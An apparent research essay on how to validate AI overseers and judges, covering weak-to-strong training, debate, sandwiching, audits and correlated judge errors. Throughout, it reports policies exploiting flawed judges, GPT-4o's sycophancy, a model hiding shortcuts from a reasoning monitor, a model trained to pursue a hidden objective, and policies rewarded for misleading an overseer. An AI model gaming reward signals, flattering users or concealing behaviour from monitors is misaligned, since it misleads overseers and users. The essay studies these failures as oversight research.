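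A more accurate judge cannot make up for instructions that leave out something important. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained policies to satisfy written criteria for medical answers. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, it did not grow. But other judges, comparing whole answers without the criteria, preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

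A policy can also train for a long time before it exploits a flaw in the judge. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two, so a check after 50 steps would have revealed none of the eight.

### How accurate a judge has to be

Gupta and Joshi report results from *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for judges that compare an answer with a reference answer. Judges that were at least 92% accurate improved the policy, while those at 81% or below left it worse than at the start. In a setting like this, improvement is useful evidence that the judge was more than 81% accurate.

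These figures are not general thresholds. Lee and colleagues' small labeler agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs and still improved its policy. But it was choosing between two summaries, so its agreement rate is not directly comparable with accuracy in marking answers right or wrong. An 81% accurate judge that made random errors should normally help too, so the weaker judges probably made mistakes that the policy could learn to exploit. A judge may also be less accurate on the answers a policy produces after training against it than on a fixed set of answers.

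### Two cases from AI companies

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

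The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it. The shared error here came from people rather than an AI judge. Both the new reward and the user trial measured whether users liked an answer, so flattery could raise scores on both.

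*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a different failure. In one training run, a penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts accidentally applied to its written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed there fell by 61%, which would have looked like a large improvement to anyone checking for shortcuts by reading the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had made the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model was doing, and Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

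## Improvement as evidence in scalable oversight experiments

Three kinds of experiment test scalable oversight on tasks with known answers. Weak-to-strong experiments measure how accurate a model becomes after training on a weaker model's labels. Human–AI team experiments measure how often people answer correctly with a model's help, and debate experiments measure how often a judge picks the right answer. Most of the team and debate experiments involve no training, so a gain in them means that the judge became more accurate. It does not show whether training a policy on the judge's verdicts would improve the policy.

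### Weak-to-strong training

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a weak model as a stand-in for people who have to supervise a model more capable than themselves. Their method compares three models:

1. The *weak supervisor* is a small pretrained model that the researchers train on correct labels for a task. It then labels new examples and makes some mistakes.
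2. The *strong student* is a larger pretrained model that trains on the supervisor's labels.
3. The *strong ceiling* is the same large model trained on correct labels instead.

The main measure is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points, a PGR of 75%. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of zero, and a worse one has a negative PGR.

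A less accurate student can have a higher PGR. In an image recognition experiment, a supervisor with 56.6% accuracy trained two students, which reached 60.7% and 64.2%. The first had the higher PGR (58% against 42%) because its ceiling was much lower. Researchers also need an answer key to calculate PGR, so they cannot use it on the tasks that scalable oversight is ultimately meant for.

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting. On 22 language tasks, PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students. Burns and colleagues then added to the training objective a term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. For the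 weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

Results were much worse when the student was a reward model for ChatGPT responses. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. This task was the closest to actual oversight of those tested, and "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" concludes that ordinary training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

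### What the student already knew

In the example with a PGR of 75%, a student that had learned only to predict its supervisor's labels would be 60% accurate. The actual student is 15 points more accurate than that, so it must be right on at least 15% of the questions where the supervisor would be wrong. Its answers to those questions contradict the labels the supervisor would have given, so it cannot have learned everything it knows from the labels. The extra accuracy could come from its pretraining, or from a tendency to learn the regular patterns in the labels and not the random mistakes.

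A supervisor grading this student's answers would therefore wrongly reject at least 15% of them. The more a student outperforms its supervisor in a weak-to-strong experiment, the more of its correct answers the supervisor would reject. The experiment is designed so that the third premise of the argument from improvement, that a signal which produces improvement is right, is false.

Burns and colleagues think that the supervisor mostly elicits abilities the student already has. In support, they found that the largest models often did about as well with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as with training on correct labels. They also used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. Probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on the untrained student and 78% after the student had trained on the supervisor's flawed labels. Training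 the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on the flawed labels had evidently made the correct answers easier to extract from the student's activations.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter student on a mixture of its own labels and those of GPT-2, a much smaller model. The researchers used other datasets with known answers to train a classifier that predicted which questions the student could already answer. They used the student's labels for those questions and adjusted GPT-2's labels for the rest to fit similar questions. On a set of science questions, GPT-2 was 64.7% accurate, and the student reached 77.9% with GPT-2's labels alone and 83.3% with the mixture. On a reading test, though, ordinary weak-to-strong training recovered only 4% of the performance gap between the supervisor and a student trained on correct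 labels, and adding the confidence term made the student worse than its supervisor.

A student can also gain because it and its supervisor know different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a supervisor with 70%. If their mistakes were independent, at least one of them would be right on 88% of the questions, which is more than enough to allow such a gain.

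### Copied mistakes

A student can have a high PGR and still copy many of its supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the student with 75% accuracy agrees with its supervisor on 95% of the questions the supervisor gets right and on 55% of those it gets wrong. Out of 100 questions, the student then gets 25 wrong, and 22 of those wrong answers match the supervisor's.

Burns and colleagues found that student models consistently agreed with their supervisors, in many cases at a rate noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy, so the students must have copied some mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best point would have added about 15 percentage points to performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks, but finding that point required the correct labels.

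They also kept the supervisor's accuracy fixed and changed which labels were wrong. With random mistakes, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, so that the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly, the student hardly improved on the supervisor. In the most extreme test, they added the supervisor's verdict to every question, as in "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR dropped from about 20% to 0.2%, or from about 80% to about 5% with the confidence term.

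A student's gain therefore depends heavily on how easily it can copy its supervisor's mistakes, as well as on how many there are. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say. A model that can predict a human supervisor's mistakes may learn to repeat them.

Later theory gives further reasons not to judge a supervisor by its student's performance. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simple kind of model, a student can learn at the best possible rate even when its teacher's error does not fall with more data. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) describes a student that learns easy features from its teacher and uses its own pretraining to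 learn hard ones the teacher cannot capture. In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025), a student with plenty of data first corrects its teacher's labels, but further training can make the student worse, much as Burns and colleagues observed.

Awano and Suzuki (2026) analyse elicitation more directly in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In their model, the target is a direction in a very high-dimensional space. Pretraining has narrowed the student's search to a subspace with s dimensions, and the supervisor's labels help it find the direction within that subspace. The number of training steps needed grows roughly as s^1.5, whatever the size of the full space. With s = 100, that is about 1,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

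The proof requires a supervisor that is already nearly right, with errors no larger than about 1/√s, or 0.1 in this case. Those errors also limit the accuracy the proof guarantees for the student. It explains how a good supervisor can draw out knowledge quickly, but it does not show that a bad one could, or that the student will outperform its supervisor.

### Limits of the benchmark scores

Burns and colleagues say that strong benchmark results alone will not justify the trust needed to align superhuman models, and that researchers must also understand when and why a method works. Many of their test questions may resemble text from pretraining, which would make the student's knowledge easier to elicit. They also measured the reward models' accuracy without training a policy against them, so the results do not show what a policy would learn to exploit.

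An experiment on chess puzzles shows that average accuracy can mislead even when every label is correct. The researchers trained models only on easy puzzles and tested them on puzzles of all difficulties. Average accuracy rose, but on the hardest puzzles, the models did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. The hardest problems matter most for scalable oversight.

### Human and AI teams

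In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either the people or the model alone. They suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found a simpler possible explanation for the result on one of the two tests, a set of factual questions called MMLU. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they did not, and they were most accurate when they sent none. The same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model.

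This fits a strategy of answering when you know the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. If a person knows a share k of the answers, and the model is right on a share m of the rest, then

team accuracy = k + (1 − k) × m

With k = 20% and m = 60%, the team gets 68% right. If the model is equally accurate on the questions the person knows, it gets 60% alone, so oversight appears to add 8 points. But the person has caught no mistakes on the questions they could not already answer. If the model improves to 95%, the team's advantage falls to 1 point, and it disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person can.

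The transcripts do not prove that participants used this strategy, because harder questions may lead to longer conversations, which would produce the same pattern. The strategy also cannot explain the gain on the other test, which asked about long stories that participants had no time to read. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on that test.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, with questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and the model answered 75% of the questions correctly. In the preliminary experiment, 192 people could question GPT-3.5 freely. Their accuracy was 55% before they consulted the model and 69% afterward, or 73% if they had also seen the model argue for both answers. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments seemed to help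 when the model was wrong.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each received 48 questions along with GPT-4's answers. They knew the model was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received questions from GPT-4 that were supposed to help them check its answer. This group was 73% accurate and the other group 74%, a difference that was not significant. Both groups would have done slightly better by accepting every answer from the model.

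Research also made participants more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong, though by less. Some took their failure to find contradicting evidence as confirmation. For the items GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Ten other people, who researched the items without seeing the model's answers, also averaged 73% accuracy. Two of them beat all 106 participants in the main experiment, but such a small group is weak evidence of how well people do without AI.

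A judge's accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to the value of its feedback. Someone who always defers to a model that is right 75% of the time will also be right 75% of the time. But as a verifier, this person accepts every answer, so J is zero and the policy learns nothing from the rewards.

### Debate with weaker judges

In early debate experiments, the debaters could often see a text that was hidden from the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues summarise the results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in this setting, and that training or selecting debaters to be more persuasive helped further. When Kenton and colleagues gave judges the same information as the debaters, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered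 on their own. Arnesen and colleagues found that training models to win debates against themselves made judges more accurate.

Many of these studies also compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that debate did better when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. This baseline is easy to beat, because a judge who always deferred to the consultant would be right only half the time. In *open consultancy*, the consultant argues for the answer it chooses, so a judge who always deferred would be right as often as the model is. Recchia and colleagues wrote in their 2026 paper that they knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model.

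*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with open consultancy using AI judges. A proposer solved a problem and defended its answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the answer was correct. The paper measured *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. A judge that approved every answer from a model that was right 75% of the time would be 75% accurate but have a macro-F1 of 0.43.

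| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Abstract puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Abstract puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points |

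The last two changes are within the noise, and the first gain was only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many correct answers as before. Reducing false positives is the more useful kind of improvement for training, because a policy can learn to exploit them.

Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. With only five pairings, this is only a plausible hypothesis. Despite the paper's title, they did not train a policy on the verdicts. The experiment therefore shows that the rewards would be more accurate, but not that they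 would produce a better model.

Carro and colleagues tested people as well as models, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides of little-known scientific and technological topics. They aimed for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028), but did not improve with a consultant assigned to one side (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

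The result for human judges is encouraging but weaker than it appears. Judges who became so confused that they guessed would also have improved, from 41.3% to about 50%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing for a group that size. The difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy could also be due to chance. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but accuracy on those rose only from 50.6% to 58.4%, with a p-value of 1.0.

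Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as an AI judge from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not statistically significant. A developer who had tried only GPT-5.2 might have concluded that debate makes AI judges more reliable.

Carro and colleagues cite work on debate by Wells and colleagues in which reinforcement learning with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning, although the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. This is a direct example of models improving under an overseer they can fool. Carro and colleagues also report that in 2026 Kenton and colleagues found less reward hacking after debate training than after ordinary RLAIF. This finding is better evidence for debate than improvement alone, because the study compares two training signals and measures exploitation directly.

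### Which baselines separate the explanations

A debate gives the judge more text than a single answer does, uses more computation, and may involve models with additional training. Separating these factors from the effect of the debate itself requires different comparisons.

| Baseline | What a gain over it suggests |
|---|---|
| The judge answers alone | The judge did not simply know the answer already |
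| One consultant argues for its preferred answer | The judge does better than by deferring |
| Two consultants argue separately | The exchange helps, beyond the extra text and computation |
| Debaters give opening statements only | The replies help |
| The critic's verdict replaces the judge's | The judge adds something to the stronger model's opinion |
| A consultant trains equally long to persuade the judge | The debate format helps, beyond the extra training |

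Few experiments include all of these, and the missing ones can matter. When Elasky and colleagues removed the replies from the debates, the judges did about as well with only the opening statements. Most of the benefit came from a single independent critique, which takes fewer resources than a full debate. Recchia and colleagues note that two separate consultants were the strongest baseline in Arnesen and colleagues' study. They also cite Roger's argument that a fair consultant should be trained to convince the judge, as debaters sometimes are.

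### Early stopping in a gridworld

A missing baseline also changed the interpretation of an experiment with *gradient routing*, a method that confines what a network learns from certain data to chosen parts of the network. An agent moved around a 5×5 grid containing a diamond and a ghost. In a small share of episodes, it earned +1 for reaching the diamond and −1 for reaching the ghost. In the rest, it earned +1 for reaching either. The agent could see which kind of episode it was in. Gradient routing clearly outperformed ordinary training.

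In a later reproduction, ordinary training first improved the agent and then made it worse, as the agent learned to exploit the unsupervised episodes. The reproduction used held-out supervised episodes to decide when to stop training. With correct rewards in only 1% of episodes, ordinary training with early stopping came close to gradient routing, though its best performance was slightly lower. Much of gradient routing's original advantage had come from training the ordinary agent for too long. Early stopping worked here because some rewards were known to be correct. Weak-to-strong training has no labels known to be correct, because they all come from the weak supervisor.

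## Evidence that would validate an overseer

Validating an overseer, like early stopping in the gridworld, requires some answers that people can trust without relying on the overseer. The kinds of evidence below need different numbers of these answers and test different premises: that the model's answers improved, that the content of the signal caused the improvement, or that a signal with this effect is also right where nobody can check.

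### Checking verdicts on the policy's own outputs

Qualified people can grade a random sample of the policy's outputs without seeing the overseer's verdicts, and then compare their grades with the verdicts. This tests premise 3 directly, at least for outputs that people can grade.

The sample has to be larger than many researchers might expect. If the overseer's error rate is e, the chance that n random checks find no mistakes is (1 − e)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate with 95% confidence, this chance has to be below 5%, so n checks that find no mistakes rule out only error rates above roughly 3/n.

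| Checks, all without an error | Highest error rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Zhu and Kang obtained their 3% bound on mislabelled data this way, from 100 checks. One mistake among the 100 would have raised the bound to about 4.7%. Even an error rate of 0.1% leaves about 1,000 wrong verdicts in a training run with a million outputs, and these can become more frequent if they follow a pattern the policy can learn.

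False positives and false negatives need separate estimates because verifiers differ greatly in how often they make each error. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones. On the same test, a language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

The check should also cover outputs from both the start and the end of training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. That study did not train a policy against the verifier. Egashira and colleagues saw false positives multiply during training, but they had built in the flaws, so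 it is still uncertain how much ordinary verifiers deteriorate.

An audit can mislead if the auditors share the overseer's weakness. For example, people who enjoy flattery would have approved many of the answers that OpenAI's thumbs-up signal rewarded. A random sample may also contain very few of the outputs that matter most, so sampling rare or difficult kinds more heavily helps.

### How many trusted labels a judge can save

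Expert checks are expensive, and it is tempting to let another model do most of them. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much this can save. They start from a method that uses a few trusted labels to correct a large number of cheap verdicts:

estimated accuracy = judge's average verdict on many outputs + average of (trusted label − judge's verdict) on a small sample

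Suppose a judge accepts 80% of 10,000 answers. On 200 other answers that experts also graded, the judge accepts 81% and the experts accept 72%. Subtracting this 9-point difference from 80% gives an estimate that experts would accept 71% of the 10,000 answers. This method has no systematic error however bad the judge is, but a bad judge makes the correction noisy.

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method of this kind can make trusted labels go further than a factor of

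1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the trusted labels. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the trusted labels no more often than the evaluated model is right (and at least half the time). The factor is then at most 2. An evaluation that would need 1,000 trusted labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with one, even if the judge supplies a million verdicts. In their tests with yes-or-no verdicts, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when the strongest models of the time judged a much weaker one.

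A high agreement rate does not remove this limit. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer has 90% agreement and saves no labels. A judge with 85% agreement could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15. Unless researchers knew more about its errors, they could use it to rank two models reliably only if the models' true scores were more than 30 points apart.

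The limit does not apply to tasks whose results are much easier to judge than to produce, and scalable oversight depends on there being many such tasks. But researchers need trusted labels to find out whether a given task is of this kind.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a related approach and builds the judge's error rates into the estimate of a model's score. In its simplest form, such a correction is

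accuracy = (share of answers accepted − false positive rate) / J

If a judge accepts 70% of answers, and its error rates before training were 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, then J (one minus both error rates) is 0.7 and the estimated accuracy is 71%. If training has raised the false positive rate to 40%, J is 0.5 and the true accuracy is 60%, so using the old error rates overstates accuracy by 11 points.

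### Control runs

Control runs test premise 2. Each takes as much compute as the original run, and each needs several repetitions because results with random rewards vary so widely.

Different controls rule out different explanations for an improvement. Assigning rewards by coin flip shows what training does when the rewards carry no information, but it may reward more or fewer responses than the overseer did. Shuffling the overseer's verdicts among the responses to each question avoids this problem, because it changes which responses are rewarded but not how many for each question. Rewarding only format shows how much the model improves from learning the format. Inverting the verdicts reverses the sign of J, so if the original verdicts were informative, training on the inverted ones should make the model worse. If the model still improves, the content of the verdicts probably did not cause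 the original gain.

The choice of base model can make all of these controls more useful. A gain is stronger evidence if neither a good prompt nor random rewards can improve the base model, as with the OLMo 2 checkpoint from the end of pre-training. A base model can also be too weak to improve under any signal, so the researchers should confirm that training with an answer key improves it.

A control may be mislabeled, as in *Spurious Rewards*, where the "incorrect" labels were partly correct. A control can also be so harmful that almost any signal would look good next to it. Zhu and Kang's random integers, for example, left the model worse than it started. The fair comparison is with the control that produced the largest gain. Even beating that control provides little evidence about premise 3, because a partly right signal can also beat every control.

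### Corrupting the signal by known amounts

Researchers can also flip a known share q of the overseer's verdicts at random and train again. This multiplies J by 1 − 2q, so flipping a quarter of the verdicts halves the signal and flipping half of them removes it. If the content of the verdicts caused the gain, the gain should shrink as q rises and match that of a random control when q reaches 50%. This tests premise 2 more strictly than a single control does because it predicts several results.

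Part of the curve may be nearly flat even when the signal matters, as in Lv and colleagues' experiment, so the result at 50% is more informative than the results at 10 or 20%. Measuring more than accuracy also helps. As Zhu and Kang increased the share of wrong labels, the model's responses became 5.2 to 23.9% shorter, which they take as a sign of weaker reasoning.

Corrupting verdicts on just one class of outputs can show whether the overseer was useful there. For the grader that judged short proofs correctly and accepted every long one, shuffling the verdicts among the long proofs would change nothing, because those verdicts are all the same. Shuffling them among the short proofs would remove most of what the policy could learn.

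Researchers can also reduce the overseer's errors by replacing some of its verdicts with trusted ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which repairing a rule-based checker's false negatives raised final accuracy from 51.82% to 54.46%. Such a gain shows that the overseer's mistakes had been limiting the policy's accuracy. No gain would mean that the mistakes did no harm to this policy on this test, though they might still matter elsewhere. Training with trusted verdicts takes many more trusted labels than an audit does.

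### Tests that experts can grade

Researchers in scalable oversight want to know how an overseer performs on questions it cannot check. They can test this with questions that experts can answer and the overseer cannot. Ajeya Cotra proposed this design, called *sandwiching*, in 2021. The name refers to the model, which is more capable than the non-experts who supervise it but less capable than the experts.

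Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, developed the proposal into a research programme. In their example, people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature. They keep adjusting the model until they are convinced they have succeeded. Clinicians then examine the result and compare it with what the model does under their own supervision. If the non-experts were wrong, the researchers change the oversight method and start again. The aim is a method that works on the first attempt, so that the experts are no longer needed.

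Bowman and colleagues' own experiment was simpler. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. Each of the two tests had five participants and 100 questions. On each test, one participant working without the model scored far above the others (84% and 89%) and beat the model's best result. The researchers excluded these two people because the design requires participants who lack knowledge that the model has, which is reasonable but leaves only four people per test.

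*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to users who want software but lack the expertise to specify it fully or check the result. Experts judge how closely the output matches what the user intended. The gap between results under non-expert and expert supervision measures how much the oversight method still misses.

Sandwiching is the closest available test of premise 3, but it takes a lot of work because each cycle needs both experts and non-experts. It can also mislead if researchers try many methods and keep the one the experts rate highest, because the experts' knowledge then influences the choice of a method that is supposed to work without them. Fixing the method and then running a final test on a new subject would reduce this problem.

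Applying these test results to questions that no expert can answer assumes that the overseer will make similar mistakes on them. This assumption is more credible if researchers can explain how the method makes up for a particular weakness. For example, a critic model that points out passages a hurried reader skipped should help with any long document, including one no expert has assessed. It would not help a reader who understands every passage but is biased about what matters. Researchers can also vary the gap in ability between overseer and model and predict how well the method will work as the gap widens. A correct prediction would be good evidence, but only for gaps that someone can measure.

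Some questions are beyond any single expert but not beyond several. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates performance on such questions from *complementary labels*, which identify an answer as wrong without giving the right one. A cardiologist may know that a patient's illness is not a heart condition without knowing what it is. Suppose each question has K possible answers, and experts rule out one wrong answer chosen at random. A model that is wrong has given the excluded answer with probability 1/(K − 1), so

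accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × share of the model's answers that the experts ruled out

If there are four options and the experts rule out the model's answer 10% of the time, the model is about 70% accurate. The formula also multiplies sampling error by K − 1, so a complementary label is less informative than an ordinary one. Complementary labels still require someone who can rule out an answer.

### Planted flaws and adversarial policies

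An audit that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a problem if one existed. Researchers can test this by planting a flaw and asking people who do not know about it to investigate.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether investigators could find a flaw deliberately trained into a model, rather than into an overseer. They taught the model that reward models have 52 particular biases, all fictional, and trained it to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. The model began to exploit the other five as well, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three teams with access to its internals and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages,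 did not find it.

If reviewers find all of 10 planted flaws, we can say with 95% confidence that they detect at least 74% of flaws of that kind. To support a claim of at least 95% with the same confidence, they would have to find about 59 out of 59. Neither result would show how well they detect other kinds of flaws, and people plant only flaws they have thought of. Marks and colleagues also warn that their exercise may have been unrealistically easy for teams with access to the training data, because a small part of it explicitly included the relevant facts.

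Another approach is to train a policy to find the overseer's mistakes, by rewarding it for outputs that the overseer scores higher than a trusted scorer does. One experiment used a simplified version of the word game Codenames, in which a model gives a clue and a fixed program guesses words from it. The true score is the number of correct guesses before a forbidden word comes up. Training with a flawless overseer led to an average score of 3.29. Another overseer in the experiment ignored two of the four forbidden words.

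| Training with the careless overseer | True score | Overseer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 2.78 | 4.22 |
| Extra reward for misleading the overseer | 1.73 | 4.00 |

The true score fell by more than a third, while the overseer's estimate hardly changed. When a second model pointed out forbidden words that the overseer might have missed, the true score was 2.95 with the ordinary reward and 2.87 with the extra reward. A method that still works against a policy trained to defeat it has passed a much harder test of premise 3 than one that has only produced an improvement.

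These tests need a trusted scorer, so researchers can run them only on tasks with known answers. They also show only what one policy found in a limited time. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge fine-tuned on the inputs that had fooled it. The fine-tuning prevented all eight training collapses that the judge's false positives had caused, but a new search still found inputs that led judges fine-tuned this way to accept 8.75 to 31% of wrong answers.

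### A second judge

Scoring the trained policy with a different judge can help with premise 1, unless the policy has learned to fool both judges. Many researchers go further and treat agreement between judges as evidence that a verdict is correct. This evidence is weaker if the judges make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli measured how strongly the judges' errors correlated and calculated

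effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The human majority may have been mistaken in some of these cases. But the panel had even fewer effective votes, 1.99, on RewardBench, which tests preferences between answers and has more clear-cut labels.

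Judges from different companies still made correlated errors. The three most similar pairs in Kohli's panel came from different families, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the number of effective votes to 1.93. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a similar result among stronger models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91 to 93% accurate on RewardBench, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56.

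Agreement between two judges is weaker evidence that a verdict is right when their errors are correlated. Suppose each judge is wrong 8% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.64% of questions, and a verdict they agree on is wrong 0.75% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 4.8% of questions, and a verdict they agree on is wrong 5.1% of the time. A researcher who assumed independence would then report an error rate below 1% for agreed verdicts, when adding the second judge had only reduced it from 8% to 5.1%.

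Errors were less correlated between judges of different strength. Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and much smaller open-weight ones. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, slightly below the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Adding judges with independent errors helps only if those judges are also accurate enough.

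A judge from another model family can help without being stronger than the model it judges. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how improbable the words of an answer were according to a second model. On MMLU, the second model rated a wrong answer as more improbable than a right one 73% of the time. The first model's own uncertainty distinguished them only 59% of the time, where chance is 50%. In one pairing of two models of the same size from different families, the figures were 90% and 50%. The size of the second model's advantage in strength made no clear difference on MMLU, but a stronger one helped when the models had to recall facts without a list of options. In some pairings on such questions, the first model's own uncertainty was the better guide.

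These were small models, and the results of Kohli and of Hossain and colleagues suggest that judges from different families of leading models may be less independent. Researchers can check this by giving both judges a few hundred questions with trusted answers and counting how often they make the same mistake. This takes far less work than an audit large enough to establish a very low error rate, and it shows how much to trust the judges when they agree.

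### Effects on outcomes

Another option is to measure whether acting on the overseer's verdicts leads to better results, regardless of whether the verdicts look correct. Canale and Soulis (2026) did this in *ReplayRCA* with agents that handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock in a simulated online shop. When an agent failed a task, they restored the shop to its exact state before a chosen step, replaced the agent's action with a supervisor model's, and let the agent continue from there five times. As a placebo, they did the same with the agent's original action.

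effect of the supervisor = success rate after its action − success rate after the placebo

When the researchers replayed the agents' own actions from random points in the failed runs, 27.7% of the attempts succeeded. Without this placebo comparison, a supervisor that did nothing useful would seem to have rescued more than a quarter of the attempts.

In a second test, five supervisors watched 62 runs heading for failure and 25 heading for success, without knowing which were which. Each could replace one action per run, just before the agent did something irreversible. Their interventions raised the success rate of the failing runs by 30.6 to 45.5 points. The supervisors intervened unnecessarily in one to eight of the 25 successful runs, with almost no effect on the outcome.

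GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at repairing runs when it had the whole run and the information that the run had failed, with an effect of 45.2 points. As a live supervisor, its effect was only 30.6 points, the lowest of the five models. The gap may be specific to this model, since three others showed no significant difference between the two roles, but it is still a reason to test an overseer in the role it will have.

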